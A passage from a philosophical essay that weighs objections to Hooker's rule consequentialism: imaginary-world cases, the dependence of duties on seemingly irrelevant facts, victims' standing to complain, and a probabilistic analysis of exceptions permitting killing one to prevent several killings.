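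Suikkanen suggests that the duty to keep promises would lose its strength because the practice could no longer serve the purpose for which people introduced it. A rule consequentialist who applies the new code would say the same, so the demon case is not a problem for her, but the angel case is a serious one. The sadist still ignores his victims' objections and uses their pain for his own enjoyment, and it is hard to believe that this becomes acceptable because an angel will compensate them later.

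The objection is therefore much stronger for cruelty than for promises. This is a slight problem for Ross too, since he listed both fidelity and non-maleficence as basic duties. Perhaps results explain some of his basic duties and not others.

The rest of this dispute depends on how far we can trust convictions about imaginary worlds. Suikkanen uses the test of narrow reflective equilibrium, which compares a theory with our moral convictions. Hooker uses it too, and Levy (2008) criticises him for this in *How Not to Argue for Rule-Consequentialism*. A wider test would also consider background theories, including theories about where our convictions come from. People's condemnation of the sadist is weak evidence against rule consequentialism if they condemn him only because they cannot imagine the angel. But if they understand that the victims will benefit and still object that the sadist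 ignored the victims' wishes, their conviction is good evidence against it.

### The wrong facts

Rule consequentialism can also seem to base our duties on the wrong facts in the actual world. Gaut pointed out that a code for the next generation depends on what that generation is like. The best code might be simpler if our children were going to be very stupid, or forbid only heinous acts if they were going to be wicked. It is hard to see why our own duties should depend on our children's dispositions. Gaut accepted that Hooker could probably avoid this by altering the details, and Hooker's later formula partly does so.

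Arneson and Portmore have raised related objections. Portmore argued in 2009 that, on Hooker's theory, how much people on Earth must sacrifice for the poor can depend on whether other people exist on a planet too far away for us to affect them. Suppose that eight billion people live on Earth, and that teaching them a more demanding duty to give would lower each person's well-being by one unit but bring the poor twelve billion units in total. Now add a planet with eight billion prosperous inhabitants and no poor people. The ideal code is for everybody, so the loss from teaching the duty doubles to sixteen billion units, while the gain to the poor stays at twelve billion.

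| Billions of units | Earth alone | Earth and the distant planet |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the poor | 12 | 12 |
| Cost of teaching the duty | 8 | 16 |
| Balance | +4 | −4 |

The ideal code includes the more demanding duty if we are alone, but not if the planet exists. A poor person on Earth could reasonably object that the planet has no bearing on what others owe her.

Some rule consequentialists let different groups have different codes, which would solve this problem. But Hooker wants one code for everyone, partly to avoid recommending different codes for Michigan and Mississippi in the 1960s. To allow different codes for different planets, he would need a reason that did not also justify different codes for different states.

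Woollard's claim that Alice must rescue the child drowning in front of her suggests a partial reply. Part of the case for this duty is that it is easy to teach. That may also look like the wrong fact, since the child needs help because she is drowning. But the child's danger can be Alice's reason to jump in, while facts about teaching explain why the code contains this duty and not a more demanding one. It seems fair for morality to take account of what human beings can learn to do.

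This reply works when the limits are Alice's own, or those of people like her, but it does not explain why the cost of teaching strangers on another planet should affect what she owes to anyone. A rule consequentialist would need a principle about whose costs count that was not invented for this case.

### The young man's complaint

If the surgeon kills the young man, everyone has reason to disapprove, but the young man has a complaint of his own. We owe many deontological duties to particular people, who have standing to complain when we break them. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deontology, Larry Alexander and Michael Moore argue that theories like rule consequentialism cannot adequately explain this standing. The problem is clearest when breaking the rule does good.

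Stratton-Lake distinguishes wrong acts from acts that wrong somebody. Someone who drives home drunk and hits nobody has acted wrongly, and everybody may disapprove of him, but arguably nobody has reason to resent him. If killing the young man were wrong only because it broke a useful code, it would be hard to see how it differed from drunk driving in this respect.

The rule consequentialist's best reply is that the ideal code can say to whom people owe each duty, and that there are good practical reasons for it to do so. Nora knows whether she still wants me to visit her brother, so it is useful that she, and not a passer-by, can release me from my promise. She is also most likely to notice if I break it. A code that gives the right to complain to the people with most at stake will probably work better than one that makes every breach a matter for the public. Under such a code, the young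 man can complain that the surgeon broke a duty owed to him.

Hurley's *Against The Tyranny of Outcomes* describes a law student who hears a similar explanation of tort law, which lets people sue those who have injured them. Her professor says that courts treat some people as victims because doing so maximises something socially beneficial, such as wealth. She wonders how a practice can be based on treating people as wronged because this is useful, rather than because anybody has wronged them.

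This objection does not quite apply to Hooker's theory, which determines which acts are really wrong, not which acts it would be useful to call wrong. But on his theory the young man's complaint still depends on the usefulness of letting victims complain. Suppose personal resentment led to endless feuds, and people were much better off in a society that taught victims to leave all complaints to a public prosecutor. On the rule consequentialist's explanation, nobody there could have a personal complaint against a murderer. The rule consequentialist might answer that victims would still have a complaint but should not press it. She would then have to explain that complaint without appealing to the ideal code.

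It seems that a person can have a complaint even if having it does no one any good. People often forgive an injury because resentment would only make things worse, and they could not forgive it if they had no complaint.

### Killing one person to prevent several killings

A rule consequentialist can answer the paradox of deontology if the ideal code forbids killing one person to prevent five other killings. Whether it does depends on what would happen if people learned an exception to this rule.

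Suppose we taught people not to kill unless this would prevent *k* other killings. Let *p* be the probability that somebody who relies on the exception has the facts right. If he is right, one person dies instead of *k*. If he is wrong, one person dies for nothing. On average, each use of the exception saves *pk* − 1 lives. Let *t* be the number of further deaths that the exception causes for each time that somebody uses it. Leaving aside the burden of teaching it, the exception does more good than harm only if

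*pk* > 1 + *t*.

If *k* is 5 and there are no further deaths, people need to be right just over 20% of the time. But killers can exploit the exception, which may lead to many further deaths. Someone who wants a rival dead could threaten to murder five strangers unless a decent person kills the rival. The threat would be pointless if nobody accepted the exception. If the exception causes three further deaths per use, people have to be right more than 80% of the time. If it causes four, it cannot do more good than harm even if people are always right.

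A rule that allowed killing one person to stop a gunman could encourage people to make threats, but no rule could encourage floods. So the ideal code might be stricter about killing one person to stop a gunman than about killing one to save the same number from drowning. Many deontologists would find this odd, since the victim loses his life in both cases.

With real people, the ideal code probably does forbid killing one to prevent five killings, though the disaster rule will allow it when enough lives are at stake. But suppose people came to judge correctly 95% of the time, and the police caught everyone who made threats. Then *pk* would be 4.75 and *t* would be close to zero, and the code would have to include the exception. A deontological constraint does not depend on *p* or *t*. If people became better judges, a deontologist would say that the constraint still applied, even though obeying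 it now led to more deaths.

Through research on murder and blackmail, we could in principle estimate *p* and *t* and so learn which rules the ideal code contains, but not whether the victim's protection should depend on those numbers. McNaughton and Rawling give a reason why it should not. If I torture someone, my relationship to him is very different from the one I would have if I failed to stop somebody else from torturing him, and I should avoid the first almost whatever the consequences. Other deontologists say instead that we are all already related as fellow human beings, and that certain acts violate that relationship. On either view, my relationship to the person I kill is the same whether I prevent five killings or none.

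McNaughton and Rawling do not think this proves that there are constraints. They say that one can spell out the intuition behind the prohibition but cannot derive the prohibition from anything more basic. Someone who does not share the intuition will want another reason not to kill one person to prevent five killings. The rule consequentialist can give them one, as long as *pk* is no greater than 1 + *t*.
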